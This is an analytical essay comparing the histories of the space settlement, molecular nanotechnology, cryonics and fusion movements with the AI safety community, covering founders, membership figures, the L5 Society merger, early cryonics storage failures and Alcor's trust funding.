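# What became of the movements for space settlement, nanotechnology, cryonics and fusion, and what their histories suggest about the AI safety community

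## What the four movements wanted and where they stand now

Since the 1960s, enthusiasts have organised around four speculative technologies: permanent settlements in space, machines that build products atom by atom, the revival of people stored at very low temperature after death, and electricity from nuclear fusion. These technologies are speculative in that advocates argue physics allows them, but nobody has yet built them as described. Most of the main organisations have survived, some for fifty years. Cryonics organisations hold more bodies than ever, and fusion companies have raised more money than ever.

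The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that funds this work, thought early on that older movements might hold lessons for the community. For its 2017 study *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Luke Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in 2016. Two were cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, and Muehlhauser saw "especially slow, anemic field growth" in both.

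The four older movements wanted a technology to arrive, whereas the AI safety community mainly wants one made safe, slowed or stopped. That technology is arriving whether or not the community gets what it wants.

### Space settlement

Space settlement means large numbers of people living permanently away from Earth and making most of what they need there. Crews have lived aboard the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but it is not a settlement, because they go home after some months and live on supplies from the ground. Settlers would have to solve several problems that station crews avoid. Rockets would have to lift everything from Earth until somebody can mine the Moon or the asteroids. Beyond Earth's magnetic field, settlers would need thick shielding against cosmic radiation. Bones and muscles waste in weightlessness, so a free-floating habitat would have to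 spin. Nobody has yet kept a large population alive for years on recycled air, water and food.

The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and others set up the National Space Institute in 1974 to build public support for spaceflight. A year later, followers of the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill, who had proposed huge rotating habitats made from lunar material, founded the L5 Society. They named it after a point in the Moon's orbit where gravity would hold such a habitat in place. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a history of the American pro-space groups, Michaud (1986) says these groups grew rapidly from 1977 to 1981 and gives several reasons for the timing. The first generation to have lived entirely in the Space Age was entering its twenties, and citizens' groups of every kind were multiplying. The Space Shuttle, which was roomier than the capsules of the 1960s, made it easy to imagine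 ordinary people going into space. Some of the leaders came from the environmental and anti-war movements, which were past their peak.

The two groups merged in 1987 to form the National Space Society, which in 2026 still gives its mission as expanding civilisation beyond Earth and settling space. It claims more than 30,000 "member-subscribers", though it is unclear how many of them pay dues. It has more than 50 chapters, according to *National Space Society*, an entry in a Florida space-tourism guide. Its goal has not changed, but there are still no settlements in space.

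### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build products by using programmed machines to position atoms or molecules. These machines, called "assemblers", would be far smaller than a cell and could in principle make almost anything that the laws of nature permit. Laboratories have moved single atoms since 1989, when IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 of them, but slowly, on a very cold surface, and nowhere near the scale of a product. At room temperature, heat would make every part of such a small machine jitter, and an atom might bond to the tool carrying it instead of the object under construction. Somebody would also have to build the first assembler without using assemblers.

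Drexler set out the idea for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson the same year. Since about 2000, the official meaning of "nanotechnology" has been science and engineering with matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which is mostly chemistry and materials science. Little of the funding for nanotechnology went to Drexler's own proposal. Open Philanthropy concluded in 2017 that molecular nanotechnology had still attracted no significant funding or scientific attention after three decades of steady advocacy by a small number of people. Nobody has built an assembler since. The Foresight Institute still operates, and its interests now extend well beyond molecular machines.

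Nanotechnology's following overlapped with that of cryonics. In The Skeptic's *The immortality cult, cryonics, and the Arizona way of death* (2026), the journalist Wendy Grossman recalls a 2007 conference on "responsible" nanotechnology where some attendees had signed up for cryonic preservation. An organiser explained that only molecular tools could repair the "whole-body frostbite" that preservation causes. Grossman writes that nanotechnology at that time "occupied the hype-and-hope position AI has today".

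### Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. A team cools the body, replaces the blood with a cryoprotectant (a kind of antifreeze), and stores the whole body or only the head in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. With enough cryoprotectant, the tissue vitrifies, meaning it sets like glass instead of forming ice crystals that damage cells.

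Large organs are harder to preserve because they cool slowly, which gives ice more time to form. Preventing the ice takes a stronger cryoprotectant solution, which is more toxic to the cells. *A High-Throughput Platform for Measuring and Predicting Vitrification Behavior*, a 2026 paper in cryobiology (the established science of how cold affects cells, tissues and organs), treats this trade-off as the central challenge. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, also from 2026, describes two more obstacles. Uneven cooling and warming can fracture large organs, and cells starve of oxygen after the heart stops until the cryoprotectant reaches them.

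Cryobiologists have made progress on preserving organs. Rat and rabbit kidneys have worked after being vitrified, rewarmed and transplanted. *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes* (2025) reports vitrifying up to three litres of solution without ice or cracks, and rewarming up to two litres evenly by mixing in iron-oxide nanoparticles and heating them with a radio-frequency coil. It also describes pig livers that were vitrified but not rewarmed. A solution is much simpler than an organ, and nobody has yet stored and recovered an organ of human size. Reviving a cryonics patient would require recovering the whole body or at least the brain, curing whatever caused the death, and repairing the damage from the preservation itself.

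The cryonics movement goes back to Robert Ettinger, a Michigan physics teacher whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* appeared in 1962. Ettinger and five neighbours incorporated a cryonics society in 1967. The two largest organisations followed, Alcor in California in 1972 (it later moved to Arizona) and Ettinger's Cryonics Institute in Michigan in 1976. Alcor counted 1,500 living members and more than 250 preserved "patients" when Attkisson visited for *(WATCH) Frozen* (2025). Grossman had found 79 patients there in 2008, so the number has grown by about 7% a year. Living membership may have fallen, since Alcor's statistics for October 2023 imply about 1,700 members, but the later figure of 1,500 could be a loose rounding. The president of the Cryonics Institute (2024) reported 2,255 members, 264 human patients and 269 pets at the start of December 2024.

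World totals are less certain. Fortune (2024) gave around 500 people. *俄罗斯在全球“人体冷冻”数量上位居第二* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 740, of whom 566 are in the United States and 109 in Russia. That count comes from the science director of KrioRus, a Russian company that sells cryonic storage and so has an interest in the figure. It is still the more believable of the two, because Alcor and the Cryonics Institute alone account for more than 500. On either count, fewer than 750 people are in storage after some sixty years of cryonics.

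Doctors are less dismissive than that number might suggest. McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 American physicians through an online platform and found that 27.9% considered it plausible that preservation could enable revival, while 47.0% considered it implausible. Their median estimate of the chance that preservation under ideal conditions would keep enough information in the brain was 25.5%. This estimate concerns the state of the tissue, and most physicians know little cryobiology, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone will ever be revived. Sympathy has not brought in large sums of money either. An Alcor member, writing in Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* (2026), sees growth but still describes a minority field with too little money and popular support.

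### Fusion power

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins light nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. The fuel is usually two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot before they collide hard enough to fuse. At such temperatures it becomes a plasma, an electrically charged gas that no solid wall can hold. One approach holds the plasma in a magnetic field, most often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Another, inertial confinement, uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

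Plasma turned out to be easier to heat than to contain. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, recounts how the United States, Britain and Russia began research separately and in secret around 1950, found containment much harder than they had hoped, and declassified the work in 1958. Large tokamaks of the 1970s and 1980s came close to releasing as much energy as it took to heat the plasma, and by the mid-1990s two of them had produced more than 10 million watts for a few seconds at a time. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy from a fuel target than its lasers had delivered to it, though far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid. A power station would need to produce a large surplus continuously, and its materials would have to survive neutron bombardment.

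Dean calls the 1970s the "Golden Age" of fusion in the United States and says the magnetic programme declined after 1980. Dean is also a participant, as head of Fusion Power Associates, an advocacy group founded in 1979, and a budget official would probably describe the period differently. Since then, private companies have taken over much of the initiative, and they have their own trade body, the Fusion Industry Association. *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) reports on the association's 2026 survey, which covered 56 companies, more than twice as many as in 2021. According to the survey, the industry raised a record $4.5 billion in a year, bringing the total to $14.2 billion, and supports more than 16,000 jobs. None of the companies has yet shown that fusion can produce electricity on a commercial scale.

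### How far each case is a movement

An advocacy movement is made up of people and organisations who work together, mostly outside government, to bring about or prevent a change. Of the four movements, the space groups fit this definition best. Michaud places them in a wave of citizens' groups whose members lobbied for causes that often had nothing to do with their jobs. He describes the space groups' members as mostly educated, white and middle-class, with many of them libertarian and prone to quarrel.

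Cryonics only partly fits the description of a movement. Its organisations hold meetings, publish magazines and argue their case in public, but they mainly provide a service to their own members. Those members have an unusually strong reason to stay, because anyone who leaves Alcor gives up what they see as a chance at a second life, while someone who leaves a space society loses little more than a magazine subscription. Molecular manufacturing had the aims and arguments of a movement but few members, and was closer to an author with a readership and an institute.

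Fusion is the least like a movement of the four. It began as a secret government programme, and for most of its history its advocates were the scientists the programme paid. Even rebellions against its direction took place within the government. By Dean's account, when Congress turned against the old strategy in the mid-1990s, a departmental advisory committee and a meeting of fusion staff in Virginia produced the new one. Fusion's history is therefore more useful for understanding dependence on public money than for understanding how outsiders win a hearing. Fusion companies have changed this only in part, since a trade association represents firms with something to sell.

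### The AI safety community

The AI safety community has several parts, which do not always agree. Technical researchers work on alignment, which means making an AI system act on the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole, and on testing whether it does. Policy groups draft rules and advise governments. Funders such as Open Philanthropy have paid for much of the technical and policy work. Campaigners, including the protest group PauseAI, want AI development to halt. Safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies work on the systems that worry the other groups. The definition of a movement covers all of these people except, arguably, the company staff, because their employers are building the technology.

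In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could control it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates organised work on AI safety from 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both institutes did mainly theoretical work, asking what a perfectly rational machine would do with a badly chosen goal.

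Neural networks, a decades-old design loosely modelled on the brain, began their rapid rise in 2012. Early in 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wide audience, and Burden et al. think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Researchers then began experimenting on real systems as well as developing theory. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the pause did not happen. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety the same year. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024.

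The contrast with the older movements is blurred by the early history of the Singularity Institute, the oldest organisation in the field. It began much as the L5 Society did, wanting to hasten a technology it expected to do enormous good. Its aim was to build advanced AI safely, and only later did it come to worry about the technology instead of hastening it. Burden et al. cannot say exactly when this changed. The safety staff inside AI companies are still partly on the side of building the technology.

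In 2023, Burden et al. described general-purpose AI models as "generally not that useful for assisting with practical tasks". As of late 2026, such models are mass-market products that can work for long stretches on software and mathematics with little supervision. Most of the AI safety community's warnings are about the prospect of a system that outdoes people in every field, which does not exist yet.

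The table compares the five movements. The peaks are the least certain entries, since a movement's membership, funding and attention can peak in quite different years.

| | Began | Aim | Main organisations | Peak | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space settlement | 1974–75 | People living permanently beyond Earth | National Space Institute and L5 Society, since 1987 the National Space Society | 1977–81, by growth of new groups | More than 30,000 "member-subscribers"; no settlement |
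| Molecular manufacturing | 1986 | Products built atom by atom under programmed control | Foresight Institute | 1986 to the 2000s, by public attention | No assembler; "nanotechnology" mostly means other work |
| Cryonics | 1960s | Preservation now, revival later | Alcor, Cryonics Institute, KrioRus | The present, by number preserved | Perhaps 740 people preserved; nobody revived |
| Fusion power | About 1950, in secret; public from 1958 | Electricity from fusion | Government laboratories, Fusion Power Associates, Fusion Industry Association | 1970s for the US public programme; the present for private money | $14.2 billion raised by companies; no commercial power |
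| AI safety | 2000 | Advanced AI made safe, slowed or stopped | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, policy and campaign groups, company safety teams | Too early to tell | AI in mass use and advancing; no general pause |

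## Founders who designed a technology and gathered a following

The movements for space settlement, molecular manufacturing and cryonics each grew up around the writings of one man: Gerard O'Neill, Eric Drexler and Robert Ettinger. O'Neill and Drexler also included a lot of engineering in theirs. In *California Dreamin’*, the historian Patrick McCray calls people like them "visioneers", a blend of "visionary" and "engineer". Visioneers make detailed studies of a technology nobody can yet build and promote it to the public and to politicians. In a passage from his later book, quoted in Reason's *Premature Prophets*, McCray adds that visioneers "built communities and networks" around their ideas.

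Unlike an inventor, who builds something that works, a visioneer designs something that present tools cannot make, which Drexler called "exploratory engineering". A visioneer also works out details that a futurist or science-fiction writer can leave out, such as how thick the walls of a city in space must be and how much the city would cost. These categories can overlap. Arthur C. Clarke's 1952 novel *Islands in the Sky* has a large space station made mostly of material launched electromagnetically from the Moon, and Clarke had published a technical paper on electromagnetic launching two years earlier.

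The visioneer category is useful for seeing what happens when one of the three activities is missing, although Turney (2013), in *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, fairly calls it fuzzy because many kinds of people who build technology have visionary moments. The Committee for the Future, which the toy heiress Barbara Marx Hubbard and her husband Earl founded in 1970, did promotion but no engineering. It proposed a citizens' expedition to the Moon on rockets left over from the Apollo programme, and got a resolution introduced in Congress. Michaud reports that most people in the space field did not take the committee seriously, partly because it lacked technical expertise. Hubbard later used her money and contacts to support O'Neill, who had done the calculations for his proposals.

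### O'Neill's colony

O'Neill was a Princeton particle physicist who reached the final round of NASA's astronaut selection in 1967 but was turned down. In 1969 he asked some of his first-year students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. Their calculations suggested that people could live inside rotating vessels several miles across. Journals rejected the idea for years, so O'Neill lectured on it at universities. The idea reached the front page of the *New York Times* after a small conference at Princeton in May 1974, and *Physics Today* published his article that September.

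The timing helped O'Neill, because in 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model of population, farming, resources, industry and pollution to argue that the Earth could not support current growth much beyond 2100. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) replied that the limit was at least 20,000 times higher if people used the asteroids. But he also calculated that humanity would use up the asteroid belt in about 500 years if population kept growing at 1.98% a year, the rate at the time. Space would only postpone the limit, and O'Neill hoped that growth would slow long before then.

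O'Neill's full-size colony was a pair of cylinders, each about four miles in diameter and 16 to 20 miles long, with alternating strips of land and window. Mirrors outside would direct sunlight in and control the length of the day. The cylinders would spin to simulate gravity. A person standing on the inner surface of a cylinder of radius *R* that turns once in time *T* feels an acceleration of 4π²*R*/*T*². With a radius of 3,200 metres and a turn every 114 seconds, the acceleration is 9.7 metres per second squared, almost the same as gravity at the Earth's surface. O'Neill assumed the structure would use steel cable of a strength available to bridge engineers in the 1920s.

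The first colony would be much smaller, a kilometre long with 10,000 inhabitants and a mass of 500,000 tons. O'Neill thought it could be ready by 1988 for $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than Apollo had cost. This was conceivable because 98% of the mass would come from the Moon, and moving a kilogram from there to the colony takes less than 5% of the energy needed to bring it from Earth. An electric launcher on the lunar surface, later known as a mass driver, would accelerate nine-kilogram loads along a magnetic track and release one every second.

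That left 10,000 tons to lift from Earth. O'Neill priced this by the pound and did not count flights. The Space Shuttle, then in development, was to carry 29 tons to low orbit, so the lift would have taken about 345 flights. O'Neill later estimated that carrying fuel for the onward journey would cut the useful load by a factor of two to four, which raises the number to between 700 and 1,400. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* cites a NASA forecast of 582 Shuttle missions in total from 1979 to 1990.

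By 1978 O'Neill had a more modest plan, reprinted in the Space Studies Institute's *SSI Newsletters* (1995), which assumed 60 Shuttle flights a year. The Shuttle discarded its 35-ton external fuel tank just short of orbit. O'Neill proposed to carry the tanks into orbit, grind them to powder and use the powder as propellant. A mass driver would fire it backwards to push the cargo on towards the Moon. Sixty flights would deliver about 1,300 tons a year to lunar orbit, more than enough for a mining base of around 1,000 tons.

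Others also expected the Shuttle to fly often. *More, Better, Cheaper*, a chapter of a 1979 NASA book, forecast more than fifty flights a year. The Shuttle actually flew 135 times in thirty years, and never more than nine times in one year. Even if every flight of its busiest year had gone to O'Neill's project, the same scheme would have delivered only about 195 tons that year, and the mining base alone would have taken five years at that rate. The Space Review's *The Visioneers* lists the Shuttle's failure to provide cheap, frequent flights among the reasons the colony plans faded.

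In the summer of 1975, about thirty scientists, engineers and social scientists studied O'Neill's idea for a space colony at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. According to Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, they found no insurmountable obstacle, but they put the cost at $100 billion, about three times O'Neill's figure of the year before. They still thought that a colony might pay for itself. O'Neill soon developed the economic case, arguing that colonists could build satellites to beam solar power to Earth. The study is decent evidence that a colony is physically possible, but much weaker evidence of what it would cost, because the estimate had tripled in a year even though O'Neill and other enthusiasts took part.

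O'Neill attracted a following, but other people organised it. Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics firm in Tucson, combined his mailing list with another and founded the L5 Society in 1975. Their stated goal was to disband it at a mass meeting in a space colony. The society had 126 members that November and never had many more than 5,000. O'Neill worried about bad publicity and kept his distance. In 1984 he was still calling the Hensons "those people in Arizona". He preferred his own Space Studies Institute, which he set up in 1977 to fund research with private donations. It had about 10,000 subscribers by the end of 1983.

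### From L5 to molecular machines

Drexler was an MIT student when he became O'Neill's first research assistant, funded largely by a grant from Hubbard. He published on asteroid mining and solar sails, and Michaud describes him as one of the L5 Society's most active board members. In a 1977 book on space colonies, he predicted, "I probably won't die on this planet."

By then his interest was turning to much smaller machines. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he argued that chemists would learn to design proteins that worked as machine parts. Machines made from these parts could build a second generation from tougher materials, and those could assemble complex products to atomic specification. He compared his argument to early theoretical work on computers, which had established what computers could do without predicting their components.

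*Engines of Creation* (1986) also covered artificial intelligence, life extension and some warnings, and sold more than 100,000 copies. It had few technical details, but *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis, analyses bearings, gears and robot arms a few atoms to a few hundred atoms wide. Drexler also calculated how far heat would make such parts wobble. For an arm of stiffness *k*, the average squared wobble of the tip is *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*k*, where *T* is the temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre keeps the wobble to about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of an atom's width, so a stiff enough arm could aim at a single atom. Whether the atom would then bond where the designer wanted depends on chemistry, and the chemist Richard Smalley later publicly disputed that it would.

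Drexler and Christine Peterson, his wife at the time and also an L5 activist, recruited the first members of the Foresight Institute from the space movement. They had also seen what could go wrong in that movement. "We didn't want it to be as mass-movement oriented as L5," the space entrepreneur Jim Bennett, who helped them start the institute, told McCray. Drexler and Peterson moved to Silicon Valley, where the software founders John Walker and Mitch Kapor gave money, as did programmers who had made money from a stock-market flotation. Software people were easier to win over than laboratory chemists. Peterson thought the software people liked the prospect of doing with atoms what they already did with bits.

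### Cryonics and fusion

Ettinger fits the concept only in part. He promoted cryonics and built an organisation, but *The Prospect of Immortality* left the hard engineering to future doctors. Others worked out parts of it. In 1972 Fred Chamberlain, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his partner Linda published one of the first manuals for preserving a patient. McCray says the question of how anyone would be revived went largely unanswered until the mid-1980s, when *Engines of Creation* devoted a chapter to molecular machines that would repair frozen tissue cell by cell. Cryonics thus had a promoter and a community more than twenty years before it borrowed a theory of repair, and that theory depended on another technology that did not exist. Its survival suggests that a following can last without a design if the organisation gives members something they want now.

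Fusion developed without a founder of this kind. Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astronomer, designed one of the first machines for containing a fusion plasma in 1951 and won government money for it the same year. Because the work was secret, he could not have gathered a following. When secrecy ended in 1958, the field already had laboratories and salaries, and its main American advocacy group came two decades later. Visioneers seem to appear where a technology has no patron. O'Neill wrote in 1978 that he would continue with private funds if Washington cut off his funding, while fusion scientists of the time had little need for such a plan.

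### Were these movements religions?

Several writers have seen a religious element in the enthusiasm for space. The sociologist William Bainbridge traced the origins of the spaceflight movement to "non-economic, impractical, personal, and primitive desires" that could be described in psychiatric or religious terms. The historian Joseph Corn compared the movement with the American craze for aeroplanes between 1910 and 1950, when believers expected flight to spread democracy, end discrimination and abolish war. Corn argued that this faith died once bombers had shown how destructive aircraft could be. He saw O'Neill, himself a keen pilot, as a prophet of the faith in space that succeeded it. Michaud, who relays both arguments, finds the parallels striking.

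Keith Henson, a founder of the L5 Society, made a similar case. In a 1985 essay for the society's magazine, *Memes, L-5, and the Religion of the Space Colonies*, he treated the colony idea as a "meme", a piece of information that spreads by prompting the people who hold it to pass it on. He suggested that such an idea could resemble a religion, but that people would stop believing it when its promises strayed too far from reality. He used this to explain why the society had drifted from promoting colonies to supporting spaceflight in general. In *Postmortem on L5* (1989), he recalled the 1975 Princeton conference as "almost religious" and said the dream became harder to believe as the Shuttle fell behind schedule and money for solar power satellites ended. Henson was a disappointed founder, and the society's successor had declined to print the piece.

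Talk of faith and prophets is weak evidence that a movement is religious, since football supporters and company founders talk that way too. How people behaved when events went against them is better evidence. Most L5 members behaved like ordinary enthusiasts and worked less hard for the cause as it became less plausible. Henson is harder to classify. In the 1970s the reason to build industry in space was the energy crisis. A few years before 1989 he thought missile defence was the only current possibility, and by 1989 his best hope was the greenhouse effect. The reasons changed but the conclusion didn't, as the religious reading would predict. But an engineer with a useful product also looks for a new customer when the old one leaves. To tell which explanation was right, somebody would have had to ask members in advance what would change their minds, and then check whether it did. Neither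 Michaud nor Henson reports that anyone did this. Even a clear answer would be evidence only about the believers' motives, not about the physics of a spinning cylinder.

The Singularity Institute, part of the early AI safety community, set out to hasten advanced AI but ended up warning about it. Such a large change of mind is evidence against the community having a fixed creed. A sceptic could reply that its deeper belief, that superhuman AI will decide humanity's future, did not change.

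### The people who link L5 to AI safety

Some of the links are direct. Drexler went from the L5 board to the Foresight Institute and, in the 2010s, to Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Peterson also went from L5 to Foresight, and was later listed as an adviser to the Singularity Institute.

The Extropians were another link between the earlier movements and AI safety. The group formed in California in the late 1980s and wanted technology to remove the limits on human lifespan and intelligence. Its founder, Max More, later ran Alcor. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote to its email list in the 1990s, before either had founded an institute, and Henson became a regular on the list. Yudkowsky has also named *A Step Farther Out*, by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, as a major childhood influence. He described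 the book as a reply to the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*. Pournelle was an L5 activist who printed the society's address in some of his books.

Yudkowsky is also the closest thing AI safety has to a visioneer. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he tried to design a goal system for a machine that could improve itself, and he later gathered a large readership through the website LessWrong. His engineering was less detailed than O'Neill's, who could calculate the stress in a steel cable, because nobody in 2001 knew what a superhuman AI would be made of. The visioneer's role matters less now that researchers can run experiments on powerful systems, and most of them entered the field long after the Extropians' heyday.

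The founders' common ancestry explains some of their tastes, such as their impatience with talk of limits and their habit of starting from what physics permits, but it is little help in predicting how their projects will end. Bennett worked for L5 and helped to start Foresight, and rocket technology from a company he co-founded went into SpaceShipOne, which in 2004 made the first privately funded human spaceflight. People in the same circle also planned a space colony and a molecular assembler, but nobody built either. Launch costs and the price of oil did more to sink O'Neill's plan than his followers' beliefs did, and AI has had no comparable shortage of money or customers. Because space settlement, molecular manufacturing and cryonics shared so many people and ideas, their disappointments are weaker evidence about AI safety than three independent failures would be.

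## Which organisations lasted, and what they gave up to last

The L5 Society planned to disband at a meeting in a space colony. No such colony has been built, but the National Space Society, which L5 became part of in a 1987 merger, still exists. Since an organisation can survive without achieving its goal, it is best to ask about the two separately.

Sociologists use the term goal displacement for an organisation's gradual replacement of its founding aim by another, often its own survival. Robert Michels gave the classic description in 1911, arguing that the officials of Europe's socialist parties had come to care more about keeping the party intact than about revolution. Some changes of aim are more innocent. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded in 1938 to fight polio and took up birth defects in 1958, after a vaccine had largely achieved its original aim. Dropping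 a failed method is not displacement either, provided the aim stays the same. Budgets are better evidence of an organisation's aim than mission statements, which can easily be left unchanged when the aim changes.

### The L5 merger

Space groups came and went quickly around 1980. In May 1980 the science writer Trudy Bell counted 39 with national ambitions and about 80,000 members in total. In July 1982 she counted 50, with just under 250,000 members, but ten of the original 39 had gone. Four had merged with others, two were defunct, and she could not trace the other four. Michaud, who reports both surveys, says about half of the 1982 members belonged to one new group, the Planetary Society. Many people belonged to more than one group, so Bell estimated the actual number of members at 150,000 to 200,000.

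L5 grew partly by absorbing other groups. In the National Space Society's *The Merger* (2012), Mark Hopkins, L5's negotiator, recalls arranging for six smaller groups to join it, which by 1984 gave L5 nearly all the local space chapters in the country. Hopkins then approached the National Space Institute, which had begun with several million dollars from aerospace companies and the machinists' union, while L5 had begun with $20 each from about 30 people. The institute refused to discuss a merger until Glenn Wilson became its executive director. The talks took three years, and for the last two Hopkins spent about 40 hours a week on them on top of a job. Most of that time went on the bylaws, because each side feared that the other's culture would take over.

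L5 got its goal of space settlement into the new society, along with bylaws that favoured chapters and volunteers. The institute kept most of its name and its Washington office, where L5's key staff moved. It also brought far more money than L5 and, by Hopkins's account, 2.4 times as many members. L5's great strength was mobilising people. In one campaign its supporters sent the president 40,000 letters asking for a space station, each in the writer's own words, and NASA's deputy administrator had them counted. The aerospace companies wanted more such support for the station. They had no formal part in the talks, but they paid many of the institute's bills, and Wilson had to consider their wishes.

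Hopkins's ratio of 2.4 institute members to every L5 member does not fit Bell's figures for 1984–85, which Michaud (1986) reprints in an appendix. Bell gives L5 9,500 members and the institute 10,000. But other accounts put L5's peak at not much more than 5,000. If the institute had 10,000 members, Hopkins's ratio implies about 4,200 for L5, which roughly agrees with the lower accounts, so Bell's figure for L5 is probably too high. Membership totals for these groups are often unreliable. Michaud's book lists a society of radio amateurs as having 6,000 members in one chapter and 1,000 in the appendix. By any of these counts, the merged society was much smaller than the Planetary Society, which had 130,000 members.

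Hopkins considers the merger a success. He was a senior officer of the National Space Society when he wrote, but some of his evidence is good. The society's telephone network could deliver 4,000 calls to a single congressional office within 48 hours, and the society occasionally checked this by having an office count the calls. Lori Garver, second in command at the institute when it merged, ran the new society for nine years and later became NASA's deputy administrator.

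But this is evidence of political reach. The parties had come together over a station for a handful of government astronauts, which fell far short of O'Neill's first colony of 10,000 people. It would be unfair to blame the merger for this change, since L5 had organised the 40,000 letters while it was still independent. The merger gave L5 a richer partner for work it was already doing. Settlement remained an official aim, but few of the society's daily activities could advance it.

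The American Interplanetary Society, many of whose first members wrote or read science fiction, became the American Rocket Society in 1934. In 1963 it merged into what is now the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional body with 37,000 members by the mid-1980s. Bainbridge, a sociologist who studied the spaceflight movement, thought that the aerospace industry had absorbed the society and that it now favoured projects with a quick return. The British Interplanetary Society, founded in 1933, was not absorbed, largely because Britain had so little space industry. It stayed out of political campaigning, published a design for an interstellar probe in 1978, and had about 3,500 members in 1984. It also achieved less with the government, which cancelled Britain's satellite launcher in the 1970s.

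### Custody of the dead

A cryonics organisation has less freedom to change its programme than a space society, which can do so without harming its members. The cryonics organisation has promised to look after people who cannot look after themselves, and letting the liquid nitrogen run out once would break that promise permanently.

The worst failure happened at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. Perry (1992) reconstructed it from records and conversations with most of the people involved. Robert Nelson, head of the Cryonics Society of California, was keeping three bodies on dry ice at a mortuary, and by March 1969 the mortician was anxious for him to remove them. The two men cut open a capsule that already held a fourth body and spent most of a night fitting all four inside. A welder resealed the capsule, and in May 1970 it went into an underground vault at the cemetery. The relatives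 had stopped paying. Nelson later told a court that he had kept the capsule going for another year and a half, so Perry infers that the four bodies had thawed by about the end of 1971.

A second capsule held three people, including an eight-year-old girl. Around mid-1974 it turned out to have been without liquid nitrogen for a long time. Nelson nevertheless froze a six-year-old boy that October and a man in 1976. These two stayed in storage until April 1979, when Nelson gave up. Reporters got into the vault and relatives sued. A court found Nelson liable for fraud, and the magazine Cryonics reported in July 1981 that the awards came to $928,594. The mortician's insurance paid $400,000, and Nelson paid only his lawyers.

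Nine people thawed at Chatsworth, and Nelson's society accepted the last two after it had already lost the first seven. Perry counts 16 failures among the 17 documented freezings up to 1973. Relatives were supposed to pay most of the money in instalments, and they had usually made no plans to be frozen themselves. One family had a man thawed after two weeks. Another man lost his place when the son who was paying moved to Australia. The only success was James Bedford, frozen in 1967, whose son kept the body in one place after another for some twenty years before passing it to Alcor.

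Poor maintenance could also cause failures. A policeman in New Jersey tended the capsule that held his wife and another person, and checked it only every seven weeks. Someone damaged it while breaking ice off the lid, and after more breakdowns both bodies decomposed. Mike Darwin, who helped to remove them, said they had lost their chance "not because of lack of money, but because of lack of sense". Cryobiologists might have supplied some expertise, but their relations with cryonicists were hostile, and Open Philanthropy thinks this may have stunted the growth of cryonics.

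Perry, Alcor's historian, concluded that only people who intend to be preserved should look after those who already are. He was himself taken to Alcor for preservation after a vehicle struck and killed him in April 2026, according to the Cryonics Society.

#### How Alcor pays for storage

Alcor avoids instalments by collecting the whole price at the start. Most members buy life insurance, transfer the policy to Alcor and name Alcor as the beneficiary, so the money arrives soon after they die. Alcor invests part of it and pays for storage out of the income. By late 1991 this fund had grown to nearly $1 million, and the directors saw a risk that somebody would win it in a lawsuit over another part of Alcor's business, or that Alcor would spend some of it in a bad year.

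They decided to put the money in a separate trust, which took almost eight years to set up. One difficulty was that the patients are legally dead and cannot be beneficiaries, so Alcor had to be the beneficiary. The trust has been irrevocable since 1999. Its five trustees must all have signed up for preservation, and none of them may work for Alcor. Three must normally have a relative or partner in storage, which is close to what Perry recommended. In 2018 most of the money moved to a second trust with its own tax status, for better protection from lawsuits.

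The prices in Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* (2022) show how Alcor divides the money. The last row is based on the assumption that the trust can spend 3% of its capital a year without the rest losing value to inflation.

| | Whole body | Head only |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum price | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Preservation procedure | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Standby team at the deathbed | $25,000 | $25,000 |
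| Paid into the trust | $115,000 | $25,000 |
| Yearly income at 3% | $3,450 | $750 |

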